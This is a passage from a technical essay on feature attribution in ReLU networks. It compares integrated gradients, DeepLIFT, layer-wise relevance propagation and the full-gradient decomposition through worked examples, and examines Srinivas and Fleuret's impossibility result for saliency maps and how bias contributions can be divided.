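2 · (5/3 + 2·9/3) ≈ 15.33 and 1 · (−5/3 − 2·1/3) ≈ −2.33.

The scores sum to 13, which equals f(x) − f(0). By the fundamental theorem of calculus, they always sum to this difference, because they add up the changes in the output along the line from 0 to x, and the output does not jump at the borders between linear regions. Gradient-times-input gives 17 because it uses the gradient at x for the whole line, including the first third, where the output rises more slowly.

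Integrated gradients also responds to bias changes that leave gradient-times-input unchanged. If the bias of a_1 goes from −1 to −1.5, a_1 switches on halfway along the line instead of a third of the way, and the integrated gradients scores become 14 and −3. They sum to 11, which equals the new output, 12, minus f(0). The output bias cancels in this subtraction, so it doesn't affect the scores.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a limited number of points. If the only point is the input itself and the baseline is zero, the result is gradient-times-input. Four evenly spaced points give 16 and −2 in this example, and 100 points give 15.36 and −2.32. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. They advise users to check the sum and add points if it is too far from that total.

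DeepLIFT uses reference activations to produce scores that also sum to the change in output from the baseline, without averaging gradients along a line. Its Rescale rule replaces a ReLU's gate of 0 or 1 with the ratio of the change in the unit's output to the change in its pre-activation. For a_1, the pre-activation rises from −1 at the origin to 2 at (2, 1) and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 2/3. The other three units are active at both points and have a ratio of 1. The final scores are again 15.33 and −2.33.

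DeepLIFT and integrated gradients do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but receive different DeepLIFT scores. Integrated gradients cannot give two such networks different scores, because it uses only the gradients of the function.

### A threshold and a plateau

Two functions, each with one input and one ReLU, show the effect of a baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues used the first, the threshold function ReLU(x − 10), to criticise the jumps in gradient-times-input. The second, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. Both functions are zero at x = 0.

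| | ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01 | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.01 | 1 |
| Gradient-times-input score | 10.01 | 0 |
| Offset | −10 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, baseline 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

On the plateau, gradient-times-input gives x a score of zero, although raising x from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this score a mistake. They require that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature get a nonzero score. Both baseline methods meet this requirement here, and neither gives any score to the biases.

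Srinivas and Fleuret defend giving x a score of zero. They prefer to score the biases too, so that the attribution does not depend on a baseline. On the plateau, the constant 1 outside the ReLU receives the whole output, and the bias inside the inactive ReLU receives nothing. These scores correctly describe the function near x = 2, where small changes in x have no effect. The baseline methods correctly describe how the function changes between x = 0 and x = 2, which is probably more useful to a reader who wants to know why the output is 1 instead of 0.

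The choice of zero still matters when the biases receive scores. If we measure the threshold function's input from 10, so that 10.01 becomes 0.01, the function becomes ReLU(x), with a gradient-times-input score of 0.01 and an offset of zero. No such shift helps on the plateau, where the gradient is zero and J·m is therefore zero for every m.

### The cost of a baseline

A baseline fixes the sum of the scores, but baselines that give the same sum can divide it differently among the inputs. In the worked network, the output is 1 at both the origin and (−1, −1), so the scores at (2, 1) must sum to 13 with either baseline. The integrated gradients scores are 15.33 and −2.33 from the origin. From (−1, −1), they are 19.8 and −6.8, because a_1 switches on three fifths of the way along the line and both inputs change by more.

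Sarpong and Commey give a simpler example: the product x_1x_2 at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets a score of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), x_1 gets 0 and x_2 gets 1, because only x_2 differs from its baseline value. They also cite Sturmfels et al., where replacing a zero baseline with the average image could reverse the sign of most scores.

Researchers disagree about how to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that an output near zero is not enough to make a baseline suitable. For example, a picture of a microscope could be slightly altered until its score for "elephant" was zero, but a heatmap that used it as the baseline would partly reflect the altered microscope. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal, like a black image or, for text, an embedding of zeros. But a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, since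 x_i − x′_i is zero, even if the network relies on that pixel. The underlying problem, according to Ancona and colleagues, is that the baseline value stands for a missing feature but is also a value that a real feature can have.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For MNIST they used a reference of zeros, which matches the background of the images. For DNA they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or an average over many shuffled copies of the sequence.

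Tan looks for a baseline that is uninformative to the network rather than to people. A black image, for example, is informative to a network that tells black images from white ones. Tan proposes using the input for which the network's class probabilities are as even as possible. Tan tested this on small artificial datasets in which only certain features determined the label, and scored each uniform baseline by how closely integrated gradients recovered those features. The best baselines were close to the inputs where the network was most uncertain. The correct attributions for MNIST are unknown, so Tan compared heatmaps with a combination of several other methods' heatmaps, which is much weaker evidence.

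### What the scores sum to

Several totals are in use, so it matters which one a text assigns to each method. In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey call f(x) − f(x′) the closest thing the field has to a universal target, and they group integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation under it.

The worked network at (2, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline where a method needs one, shows the difference:

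| Method | Scores | Sum | Total stated in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 18, −1 | 17 | f(x) − f(x′), only if f is linear |
| Integrated gradients | 15.33, −2.33 | 13 | f(x) − f(x′) = 13 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | 15.33, −2.33 | 13 | f(x) − f(x′) = 13 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (simplest rule) | 16.87, −2.87 | 14 | both f(x) = 14 and f(x) − f(x′) = 13 |
| FullGrad, as printed | 15, −4 | 11 | f(x) = 14 |

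Layer-wise relevance propagation reaches 14 here because of how its simplest rule treats biases. The rule starts with the output and divides each unit's share among the units below it, in proportion to their weighted activations. The taxonomy's version leaves biases out of this division, so the inputs receive the biases' share. The scores sum to the output, but they don't show that part of it came from the biases.

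The last row concerns FullGrad, the method that Srinivas and Fleuret built to include the biases. Sarpong and Commey give its score for input i as

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_ℓ f_ℓ^bias(x),

where f_ℓ^bias is the contribution of the biases in layer ℓ. They state that these scores sum exactly to f(x). However, the bias term has no index i, so the formula adds the whole offset to every input. With d inputs, the scores sum to J·x + d·c instead of J·x + c. At (2, 1) this counts the offset of −3 twice, which gives 15 and −4. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, it would count the offset 150,528 times.

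The taxonomy is also inconsistent about what FullGrad's attributions sum to. Its text says the total is f(x) rather than f(x) − f(x′), but one of its tables lists the method as complete against a zero baseline. The identity Srinivas and Fleuret proved avoids both problems by keeping the biases separate from the inputs and counting each bias once, which gives 18 − 1 − 3 = 14.

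## Why one fixed score per input cannot account for the output

The worked network has only two inputs, but accounting for its output at (2, 1) takes three terms: 18 − 1 − 3 = 14. Two terms would be enough if each input had a weight that stayed the same throughout the activation region and the weighted inputs added up to the output. No such weights exist in a region where the offset is not zero.

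To see why, suppose that the weights S_1, …, S_d satisfy

S·x = J·x + c

for every x in the region. Raise x_i by an amount h small enough to stay in the region, and leave the other inputs alone. The left side changes by S_i·h and the right side by J_i·h, so S_i = J_i. Repeating this for each input gives S = J, and subtracting J·x from both sides leaves c = 0.

In the worked network, the output is 14 at (2, 1) and 23 at (3, 1). The only weights that fit both points are 9 for the first input and −4 for the second. At (2, 1.5), which lies in the same region, these weights give 12, but the output is 13.5.

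Measuring from a baseline x′ changes little. The same steps again give S = J, and the gradient usually gives the wrong total when x′ and x lie in different regions.

### An impossibility result for saliency maps

The argument so far assumes that the explanation multiplies each weight by its input and adds the products. Srinivas and Fleuret make a broader claim, which covers any way of combining the scores with the input. They start with two kinds of importance. An input is locally important if changing it would change the output a lot, and globally important if it accounts for a large part of the output's value. They turn each idea into a mild requirement on a saliency map, which here means any list of d scores for d inputs.

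The local requirement is weak dependence, which means that a map is constant on each region and depends only on that region's J and c. The gradient meets this requirement, but gradient-times-input does not, since the score of x_1 in the worked network rises from 18 at (2, 1) to 27 at (3, 1). Srinivas and Fleuret also list guided backpropagation as weakly dependent, but it alters the backward pass, so it can produce different maps for two networks with the same J and c.

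The global requirement is that one can recover the output from the map and the input. Formally, there must be a function φ such that

φ(S(x), x) = f(x)

for every network f and every input x. Srinivas and Fleuret call this completeness, but "recoverability" avoids confusion with scores that sum to a total. Scores that sum to the output are recoverable, because φ can simply add them. The gradient is not, because 9x_1 − x_2 − 3 and 9x_1 − x_2 have the same gradient and different outputs. Gradient-times-input fails for the same reason.

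The definition needs the words "for every network". A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper objected that one could choose φ(S(x), x) = f(x), which would make any map complete, even a blank one. The published definition rules this out by requiring a single φ for all networks, but the restatement in the paper's supplement omits that condition.

Proposition 1 in the paper states that, in general, no saliency map satisfies both requirements. In the proof, Srinivas and Fleuret consider all the functions that share the same regions. In any one region, d + 1 numbers specify such a function (the d entries of J, plus c), but the map has only d scores. They conclude that two different functions must have the same scores there. Since φ depends only on the scores and the input, it must return the same output for both functions throughout the region. But two affine functions that agree throughout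 a region have the same J and the same c, which contradicts the assumption that the functions are different.

Bias-free networks escape this contradiction. Their offset is always zero, so d numbers are enough, and the gradient meets both requirements.

### Repairing the proof

A real number has infinitely many digits and can therefore encode two real numbers, so counting alone does not show that two functions must share their scores. For example, f(x) = 0.25x + 0.71 has one score. Alternating the digits of 0.25 and 0.71 gives a score of 0.2751, from which φ can recover the slope and the offset and compute the output for any x. If the slope or offset can lie outside the range from 0 to 1, a one-to-one function such as the logistic function can first map both into it. With more inputs, the first score encodes the offset together with the first gradient component, and the other scores are the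 remaining gradient components. These scores are constant on each region and the output can be recovered, so the proposition is false as written.

Such a score would make a poor explanation. It also jumps from about 0.2742 to 0.2751 as the slope rises to 0.25 from just below. Requiring the scores to vary continuously with J and c rules out this trick. The requirement is modest, since the gradient meets it, as does any map that computes its scores from J and c by adding and multiplying.

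If the score varies continuously with the function, two different affine functions must have the same score. For one input, each affine function can be represented as a point in a plane, with its slope on one axis and its offset on the other. At each point on a circle in this plane, we can subtract the opposite point's score from the score there. Moving halfway around the circle swaps the two points, so the difference changes sign. Because the difference varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere along the way, and the two opposite points there are different functions with the same score.

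For more inputs, the same conclusion follows from invariance of domain, a theorem Brouwer published in 1912. By this theorem, a continuous one-to-one map from n-dimensional space into itself has an open image, meaning that all points close enough to a point in the image are also in the image. Suppose the map from J and c to the d scores were continuous and one-to-one. Adding a zero to the end of each list of scores would then give a continuous one-to-one map from (d + 1)-dimensional space into itself. But every list in its image would end in zero, so the image would exclude nearby lists that end in other numbers and could not be open.

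The proof has another gap because it lets J and c vary independently in each region. Most functions built this way are discontinuous, but ReLU networks are continuous. Adding the same affine function to the network's output everywhere closes this gap. This can change J and c by any amount, while keeping the output continuous and leaving the places where the gradient changes where they were. The result is still a ReLU network, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

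Srinivas and Fleuret also prove a version with a baseline, in which φ receives both inputs and both maps and must return f(x) − f(x′). Their proof ends with a condition on the two regions' offsets, which they note does not hold in general. For continuous functions, it is safer to compare networks that are identical near the baseline and differ near x, with further regions joining the two parts. The baseline's map and output are then the same for all these networks, and the earlier argument applies near x.

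The proposition excludes only maps with d scores, so adding one number is enough to avoid it. As Armenta points out, a list of J and c meets both requirements. In the worked network this list is (9, −1, −3) at both (2, 1) and (3, 1), and J·x + c recovers the output. The output can also be recovered from the knowledge matrix, which multiplies each entry of J by its input, but the matrix is not constant, changing from (18, −1, −3) to (27, −1, −3). It also loses information when an input is zero, because that input's score is zero whatever its gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret's own solution adds many more numbers, one for each bias.

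### An example with integrated gradients

The scores of integrated gradients always sum to the change in output from the baseline, so they cannot be constant on each region. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the consequences with a function of two inputs that equals x_1 + 3x_2 when both inputs are at most 1, 3x_1 + x_2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise.

Along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to a point (t, t), the gradient is (1, 3) up to (1, 1) and (3, 1) after that. For t above 1, the score is 1 + 3(t − 1) for x_1 and 3 + (t − 1) for x_2. So x_2 scores higher at (1.5, 1.5), the inputs tie at (2, 2), and x_1 scores higher at (4, 4). Yet all three points have the same local affine map, in which the output is three times as sensitive to x_1 as to x_2. Srinivas and Fleuret call the scores at the first two points counterintuitive.

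A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper objected that this function is not continuous and asked for an example closer to a ReLU network. The objection is correct. The output is 3.5 at (0.5, 1) but drops to 0 as soon as x_2 rises above 1, and no ReLU network can reproduce that jump. The published paper still uses the example.

The same pattern does occur in a ReLU network with a single bias:

f = ReLU(x_1 + 3x_2) + 4·ReLU(x_1 − 1).

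For positive inputs, a ReLU network can have a gradient of (1, 3) when x_1 is below 1 and (5, 3) when x_1 is above 1. At (t, t), with t above 1, its integrated gradients scores from a zero baseline are 1 + 5(t − 1) for x_1 and 3t for x_2.

| Input | Original function: output | Original function: scores | ReLU network: output | ReLU network: scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5, 3.5 | 8 | 3.5, 4.5 |
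| (2, 2) | 8 | 4, 4 | 12 | 6, 6 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10, 6 | 28 | 16, 12 |

The discontinuity therefore does not cause the reversal, and integrated gradients is not in error. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5), x_2 contributes more to the rise in the output because x_1 has the smaller slope for the first two thirds. The scores mislead only a reader who takes them for sensitivities at the endpoint.

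### Is weak dependence desirable?

Srinivas and Fleuret argue for weak dependence by analogy with linear models, where people commonly visualise one set of weights for all inputs. A ReLU network has one affine map per region, so it should have one explanation per region. They also suggest that the conflict between the two requirements caused earlier disputes. Shrikumar and colleagues criticised gradient methods for giving an input a score of zero where the output is flat, which judges local methods by a global standard. Kindermans and colleagues criticised some global methods for failing a requirement much like weak dependence.

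Another reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper doubted that weak dependence is desirable, because a tiny change in the input can change the explanation abruptly if it crosses a border between regions. The reviewer gave the threshold function ReLU(x − 10) as an example and allowed that weak dependence might make such jumps necessary. Weak dependence does make them necessary, unless the map gives the same explanation for every input. A weakly dependent map is constant within each region, so if it does not jump at any border, neighbouring regions have the same scores, and therefore all regions do.

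Weak dependence thus conflicts with robustness, which requires the scores to vary continuously with the input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) includes robustness in its survey of proposed axioms. Gradient-times-input has neither property, since its scores change within regions and jump between them.

Weak dependence guarantees less in practice when the regions are small. Even small networks have many regions, so two almost identical photographs can easily fall into different regions of a large classifier. Weak dependence then allows their heatmaps to be completely different. This makes it a poor requirement for heatmaps that people will compare across similar images, though it is sensible for a description of the local affine map.

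Srinivas and Fleuret use "weak dependence" for dependence on the input, but *Rethinking interpretation* (2023) adapts the term to describe a flaw in which a saliency method depends too weakly on the classifier. In the paper's example, a method produces nearly the same map for a panda and a queen because their silhouettes are similar, even though the two images lie in separate regions.

### Three axioms and a remainder

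Dropping weak dependence leaves more freedom, but perhaps less than one would expect. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider three axioms from Sundararajan and colleagues: completeness relative to a fixed baseline x′, sensitivity, and linearity. Sensitivity requires a score of zero for any input that never affects the output. Linearity requires the scores for f + λg to equal the scores for f plus λ times the scores for g.

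Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a method satisfies all three, its scores φ(x, f) for a smooth function f have the form

φ(x, f) = ∇f(x_0) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, x_0 is any chosen point, and R is what remains of f after subtracting its first-order Taylor approximation at x_0. With x_0 = x and a baseline of zero, the first term is gradient-times-input.

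Linearity allows the proof to score each part of the approximation separately. The constant part does not depend on any input, so by sensitivity it adds nothing to the scores. The part that is linear in input i depends only on that input, so the other inputs score zero on it. By completeness, input i's score is then the whole change in that part, (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i.

"Smooth" here means f has continuous second derivatives. To bound the remainder, Taimeskhanov and Garreau also assume that all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that changing the model's output by at most ε changes the list of scores at x by at most L·ε. The remainder's scores then have norm at most L·d·M/2, where M is the largest curvature of f, measured by its second derivatives. For a linear model, M is zero, and the method must equal gradient-times-input if the baseline is zero.

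A ReLU network has kinks at its borders, so it is not smooth. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose rounding off the kinks and then shrinking the rounded regions to nothing. But as these regions shrink, the gradient changes by the same amount over a shorter distance, so M grows without limit and the bound becomes useless.

The formula still holds, even without rounding, because one can subtract the local affine map from the network directly. With a baseline of zero, the scores must sum to f(x) − f(0) = J·x + c − f(0). Gradient-times-input contributes J·x, so the remainder's scores sum to c − f(0).

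In the worked network at (2, 1), the remainder is −3 − 1 = −4. Gradient-times-input gives scores of 18 and −1, while integrated gradients gives 15.33 and −2.33. The differences, −2.67 and −1.33, sum to −4. For the ReLU network in the table, the remainder at (1.5, 1.5) is also −4, but x_1 receives all of it. The score of x_1 falls from 7.5 to 3.5 while that of x_2 stays at 4.5, which reverses their order. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that methods satisfying the axioms can produce scores similar to gradient-times-input. That is convincing for nearly linear models, but in a ReLU network the remainder can be large, and the axioms do not determine how to divide it.

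Taimeskhanov and Garreau also show that completeness needs a baseline. For a constant model such as f(x) = 5, whose output comes entirely from its bias, sensitivity gives every input a score of zero, so the scores sum to 0 instead of 5.

Even with a baseline, a local version of sensitivity fails if it requires a score of zero for any input that has no effect within some small distance of its current value. Taimeskhanov and Garreau refute it with a step function, but the plateau function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) also works. At x = 2, small changes have no effect, so the score must be zero. But with a baseline of x = 0, the score must also be 1 to account for the output's rise from 0 to 1.

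They respond by keeping linearity and dropping the other two axioms, which they consider too restrictive. In their framework, one chooses scores for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then builds the full model's scores from these. For a ReLU network, each score is a weighted sum over all the linear regions. Each term uses the region's affine map, including its offset, evaluated at a central point of the region. In one version, the score of an input is the average output when that input stays fixed and the others vary over their whole range. The offsets now affect the scores, but for the constant model f(x) = 5 every input gets a score of 5.

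## Dividing the offset among the individual biases

Of the three ways to compute the offset, only the one that Srinivas and Fleuret use shows how much each bias contributes. That contribution is the bias multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. However, two networks that compute the same function can divide the same offset very differently.

### The full-gradient decomposition

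The proof turns every bias into a weight. Take the bias b_j of unit j and replace it with b_j·t_j, where t_j is an extra input that always equals 1. The network still computes the same output, but it no longer adds any constants, because each pre-activation is now a weighted sum of activations and inputs. Multiplying all the inputs, old and extra, by some k > 0 therefore multiplies every activation by k, and the output too. The enlarged network is positively homogeneous, so Euler's identity applies:

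f = Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ t_j · ∂f/∂t_j.

The extra inputs exist only in the proof, so the last step is to remove them. Let δ_j be the derivative of the output with respect to the pre-activation of unit j. Since b_j and t_j enter the network only as the product b_j·t_j, the chain rule gives ∂f/∂t_j = b_j·δ_j and ∂f/∂b_j = t_j·δ_j. At t_j = 1, the second equation says that δ_j = ∂f/∂b_j, and substituting this into the first gives

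f(x) = Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j · ∂f/∂b_j.

This is the full-gradient decomposition. Srinivas and Fleuret call the enlarged network linear in their supplement, which is true only within one activation region, but the proof needs only homogeneity. In the worked network, for example, the output at (2, 1) is 14, and doubling both inputs and all five biases doubles it to 28.

The contributions at (2, 1) are:

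| Bias of | Value | Derivative of the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a_1 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| a_2 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| u | −3 | 3 | −9 |
| v | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The biases' contributions at this input sum to the offset of −3, but their absolute values sum to 25, so the contributions mostly cancel.

The derivatives in the table depend only on weights and gates, so the contributions are constant within an activation region.

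### Splitting the output at a hidden layer

The same identity holds for any upper part of the network. If one treats the activations of a hidden layer as the inputs, the layers above them form a smaller ReLU network, and its output is

f = Σ a_k · ∂f/∂a_k + Σ b_j · ∂f/∂b_j,

where the first sum runs over the units of the chosen layer and the second over the biases of later layers only. At (2, 1), the first hidden layer has activations of 2 and 3 and derivatives of 4 and 5. The activations therefore account for 8 + 15 = 23 and the later biases for −9 − 1 + 1 = −9.

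| Where the split is made | From inputs or activations | From later biases | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 17 | −3 | 14 |
| First hidden layer | 23 | −9 | 14 |
| Second hidden layer | 13 | 1 | 14 |

Moving the split up one layer transfers that layer's bias contributions from the third column to the second. The first layer's biases contribute 6, which raises the second column from 17 to 23, and the second layer's contribute −10, which lowers it to 13. In a network without biases, the second column equals the output at every layer.

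Grabska-Barwińska describes this family of decompositions and applies it to VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. For a photograph of a gazelle, the network's output for the class "gazelle" is 23.7. One decomposition splits this output exactly into the activation scores in layer 6 and the bias contributions of layers 7 to 16. In ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, the output for the same photograph is 18.3, but the activation scores in many layers sum to a negative number, so the later biases must contribute more than the whole output. Most of these biases come from batch normalisation.

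Srinivas and Fleuret wrote that, as far as they knew, theirs was the only exact representation of a network's output apart from the usual one in terms of weights and biases. The splits show that there are others, at least one for each layer. They also show that the value of "the part of the output due to biases" depends on which layer counts as the input.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The idea of giving the biases a share of the output is older than the full-gradient decomposition. It appears in work on layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach et al. introduced in 2015. This method passes the output down through the network, and each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units below it. Unit i receives

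R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j,

where a_i is its activation, w_ij is its weight into unit j, and z_j is the pre-activation of unit j. In practice a small number ε in the denominator prevents division by values close to zero.

Whether the inputs' scores sum to the output depends on how the biases are treated. Suppose z_j includes the bias and the bias receives its own share of the relevance. At (2, 1) in the worked network, the output is 3·5 − 2 + 1, so u receives 15, v receives −2 and the output bias receives 1. The pre-activation of u is 2 + 6 − 3 = 5. Its relevance of 15 is three times as large, so a_1 receives 6, a_2 receives 18 and the bias of u receives −9. The pre-activation of v is −2 + 3 + 1 = 2 and its relevance is −2, so each term changes sign, and a_1 receives 2, a_2 receives −3 and the bias of v receives −1.

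Now a_1 has a relevance of 8 and a_2 has 15, the same as in the split at the first hidden layer. One more step gives 18 to x_1, −1 to x_2, −4 to the bias of a_1 and 10 to the bias of a_2. These equal the gradient-times-input scores and the bias contributions.

The 2016 proof by Shrikumar and colleagues shows why the two methods agree in every ReLU network. Each intermediate unit's activation appears once in a denominator, when the unit passes relevance down, and once in a numerator, when it receives relevance from above, so the two cancel. If the output's relevance equals its value, only the lowest unit's activation and the product of the weights remain, and summing over paths gives activation times gradient. The cancellation also removes the need for ε, since gradient-times-input is the exact limit as ε goes to zero. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues described the two methods as equal "within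 a scaling factor". This factor is 1 when the process starts from the logit, and differs when it starts from another number, such as a probability.

Shrikumar and colleagues added in 2016 that relevance is conserved only if the denominators include the bias. This holds if the bias also keeps its share. Otherwise, the inputs receive 18 and −1, and the remaining −3 is lost. Armenta points out that the usual scores then fall short by exactly the offset. The simplest rule, described earlier, avoids this shortfall by leaving the biases out of the denominators.

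Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, made the role of the biases explicit by assuming that each one comes from a constant input neuron with an activation of 1. Under this assumption, they proved by working down from the top layer that relevance propagation equals gradient-times-input for networks with ReLUs and max-pooling. They concluded that gradient-times-input validly decomposes the function the network computes at a given input, but warned that it treats every input direction as informative. In their tests on MNIST, its heatmaps were crisp on clean digits and got worse as they added noise, so an exact decomposition did not guarantee a useful heatmap.

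A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper cited both of these results, along with a figure in the 2017 DeepLIFT paper that assigns −10 to a bias. The reviewer concluded that treating biases as inputs and scoring them was not new in 2019, but that extending the idea to smooth activation functions was. The published paper acknowledges two of the three precedents and says that neither built an attribution method on the observation. This division of credit seems fair, because the earlier papers used the identity to relate two existing methods, while Srinivas and Fleuret made the bias contributions part of the explanation.

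### What a single bias contribution measures

A bias's contribution is the amount by which the output would fall if that bias were set to zero and all the gates stayed the same. At (2, 1), the output actually falls by this amount when any single bias is set to zero. For example, setting the bias of u to zero raises the output from 14 to 23, which matches its contribution of −9.

Removing several biases together can change the output by an amount that differs from the sum of their individual contributions. The five contributions sum to −3, so removing all five biases should raise the output to 17. The actual output is 15, because v has a pre-activation of −2 without its own bias and those below it, and so outputs zero.

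The bias of an inactive unit contributes 0, but removing it can still change the output. At (0.2, 0.5), setting the bias of a_1 to zero raises the output from −0.5 to 2.3, because the bias was keeping a_1 off. The contributions account for the constants that reach the output, but not for how biases affect which units are active.

The sign of a bias's contribution can also mislead. The same reviewer gave the example y = 10 − ReLU(b − x). With b = 5 and x = 2, the unit's activation is 3 and the output is 7. The score of x is 2, the bias inside the unit contributes −5 and the output bias contributes 10. Raising x raises the output, as its positive score indicates. The −5 comes from a unit that responds to x, but placing it at the position of x in a heatmap would wrongly suggest that x lowers the output.

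The reviewer also doubted that the full list was useful as an explanation. One could call the activations of all the intermediate units an explanation of the output, since they determine it, but nobody would learn much from reading them. The reviewer placed a list of bias contributions somewhere between those activations and a map of input scores. Srinivas and Fleuret answer that a group of pixels, such as a bicycle wheel, may be critical even when a pixel by itself is unimportant. A unit in a convolutional layer depends on a group of pixels, so they interpret its bias contribution as the importance of that group.

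This reading is hard to defend for a single contribution, because the contribution is proportional to the unit's bias. A unit with zero bias can respond strongly to a wheel, but its contribution would be zero however much its activation raised the output. Multiplying the unit's activation by its gradient, as in the hidden-layer splits, measures its share of the output more directly.

### One function, many divisions

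The function f(x) = x needs no biases, but a ReLU network can compute it with large ones. For inputs above −100,

x = ReLU(x + 100) − 100.

The hidden bias contributes 100 and the output bias contributes −100. Replacing 100 with 1,000,000 would change these contributions to 1,000,000 and −1,000,000, but would not change the function on any ordinary range of inputs.

Grabska-Barwińska gives a general form of this example, in which the weight into the hidden unit can also be negative. (The printed formula has a plus sign before its last term where it needs a minus.) With a weight of −1, the network becomes 100 − ReLU(100 − x), which equals x for all inputs below 100. At x = 3 the versions compare as follows:

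| Network | Input score | Hidden activation times gradient | Hidden bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | none | none | none |
| ReLU(x + 100) − 100 | 3 | 103 | 100 | −100 |
| 100 − ReLU(100 − x) | 3 | −97 | −100 | 100 |

All three networks give the input a score of 3 and have an offset of zero. The hidden unit's score is 103 in one network and −97 in another, so the hidden-layer splits also depend on the implementation. Grabska-Barwińska suggests that this dependence explains why activation scores in ResNet-50 change sign from layer to layer. Without biases, a single ReLU unit can pass on a positive signal only through a positive weight, so the network with the negative score would be impossible.

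These examples rely on a limited range of inputs, but Armenta's network g, described earlier, does not. With 100 in place of 1, it gives

x = ReLU(x − 100) − ReLU(100 − x) + 100

for every x. The active hidden unit's bias contributes −100 and the output bias contributes 100, although nothing about the function's behaviour at any input could justify these contributions.

Raising the bias of a_1 from −1 to 0, lowering that of u from −3 to −4 and raising that of v from 1 to 2 also changes the division in the worked network. Near (2, 1), the output stays the same because the larger activation of a_1 exactly compensates for the changes to u and v. The contributions change from −4, 10, −9, −1 and 1 to 0, 10, −12, −2 and 1. Both lists sum to −3 because, by Armenta's invariance result, the total depends only on the local function.

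The rescaling and reordering of units described earlier don't change how the offset is divided among the biases. Rescaling doubles a bias but halves its derivative, so their product is unchanged, and reordering changes only the order in which the contributions are listed. Replacing a unit with two identical copies, each with its outgoing weights halved, splits the unit's contribution into two equal parts.

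Another reviewer had asked whether the method satisfied implementation invariance, which requires that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, and assumed that it did not. The examples confirm that the individual contributions do not satisfy it.

### Sensitivity to every parameter

Srinivas and Fleuret present dependence on the parameters as an advantage. They start from a test by Adebayo et al. (2018), which replaces a network's trained parameters with random ones and checks that the saliency map changes. If the map stays the same, it cannot be describing what the network learned. Methods that use only the input gradient fail a version of this test because they ignore the output bias. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that the full-gradient decomposition passes because it responds to any parameter that affects the output.

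The formal claim is that the derivative of the full list (the gradient J and all the bias contributions) with respect to a parameter is zero if and only if the derivative of the output is zero. The "only if" direction follows from the identity, because J and the contributions determine the output at a fixed input, so the output cannot change if none of them changes. The converse is false. For f(x) = wx at x = 0, changing w changes the gradient but leaves the output at zero.

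This sensitivity does not require dividing the offset. J and the total offset c completely specify the function near the input, so any parameter change that affects the function there must change J or c. Reporting c as a single number already passes the test that gradient-only methods fail. The individual contributions also respond to changes that leave J and c the same, but those changes have no effect on the function near that input.

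These biases may still affect the output at other inputs. For instance, the hidden bias in ReLU(x + 100) − 100 sets where the unit switches off. But the three-term version of x has equally large contributions and no such point, so one cannot infer distant behaviour from the contributions alone.

The division is therefore better suited to studying a particular network than to explaining its predictions. A trained network has one set of parameters, and the contributions correctly describe how constants move through it, so it makes sense to compare them between two inputs to the same network. Comparing them between two networks requires comparing the parameters too, because a large contribution may cancel another in the same network. The FullGrad map takes absolute values before adding contributions, so both halves of a cancelling pair would count towards it.

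### Smooth activation functions

Many newer networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. They have no activation regions, and in general gradient-times-input does not sum to the output even if every bias is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret extend the decomposition by replacing each activation function σ with its tangent line at the current pre-activation z:

σ(z) = σ′(z)·z + β, where β = σ(z) − σ′(z)·z.

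They call β, the height at which the tangent line crosses the vertical axis, an implicit bias. It is always zero for a ReLU. For other functions, β acts like a bias that the unit adds after its activation function, and its contribution is β times the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's activation.

The GELU, a common choice in language models, is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its derivative is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the standard normal density, so the implicit bias is

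β = zΦ(z) − z·(Φ(z) + zφ(z)) = −z²φ(z).

At z = 1 this is −0.242. It is never positive, its magnitude peaks at 0.294 when z = ±√2, and it approaches zero for large positive and negative z, where the GELU is close to a ReLU.

For f(x) = 3·GELU(x − 1) at x = 2, the pre-activation is 1 and the output is 2.52. The gradient is 3.25, so x has a score of 6.50. The explicit bias of −1 contributes −3.25, and the implicit bias contributes 3·(−0.242) = −0.73. The three contributions sum to the output, 2.52.

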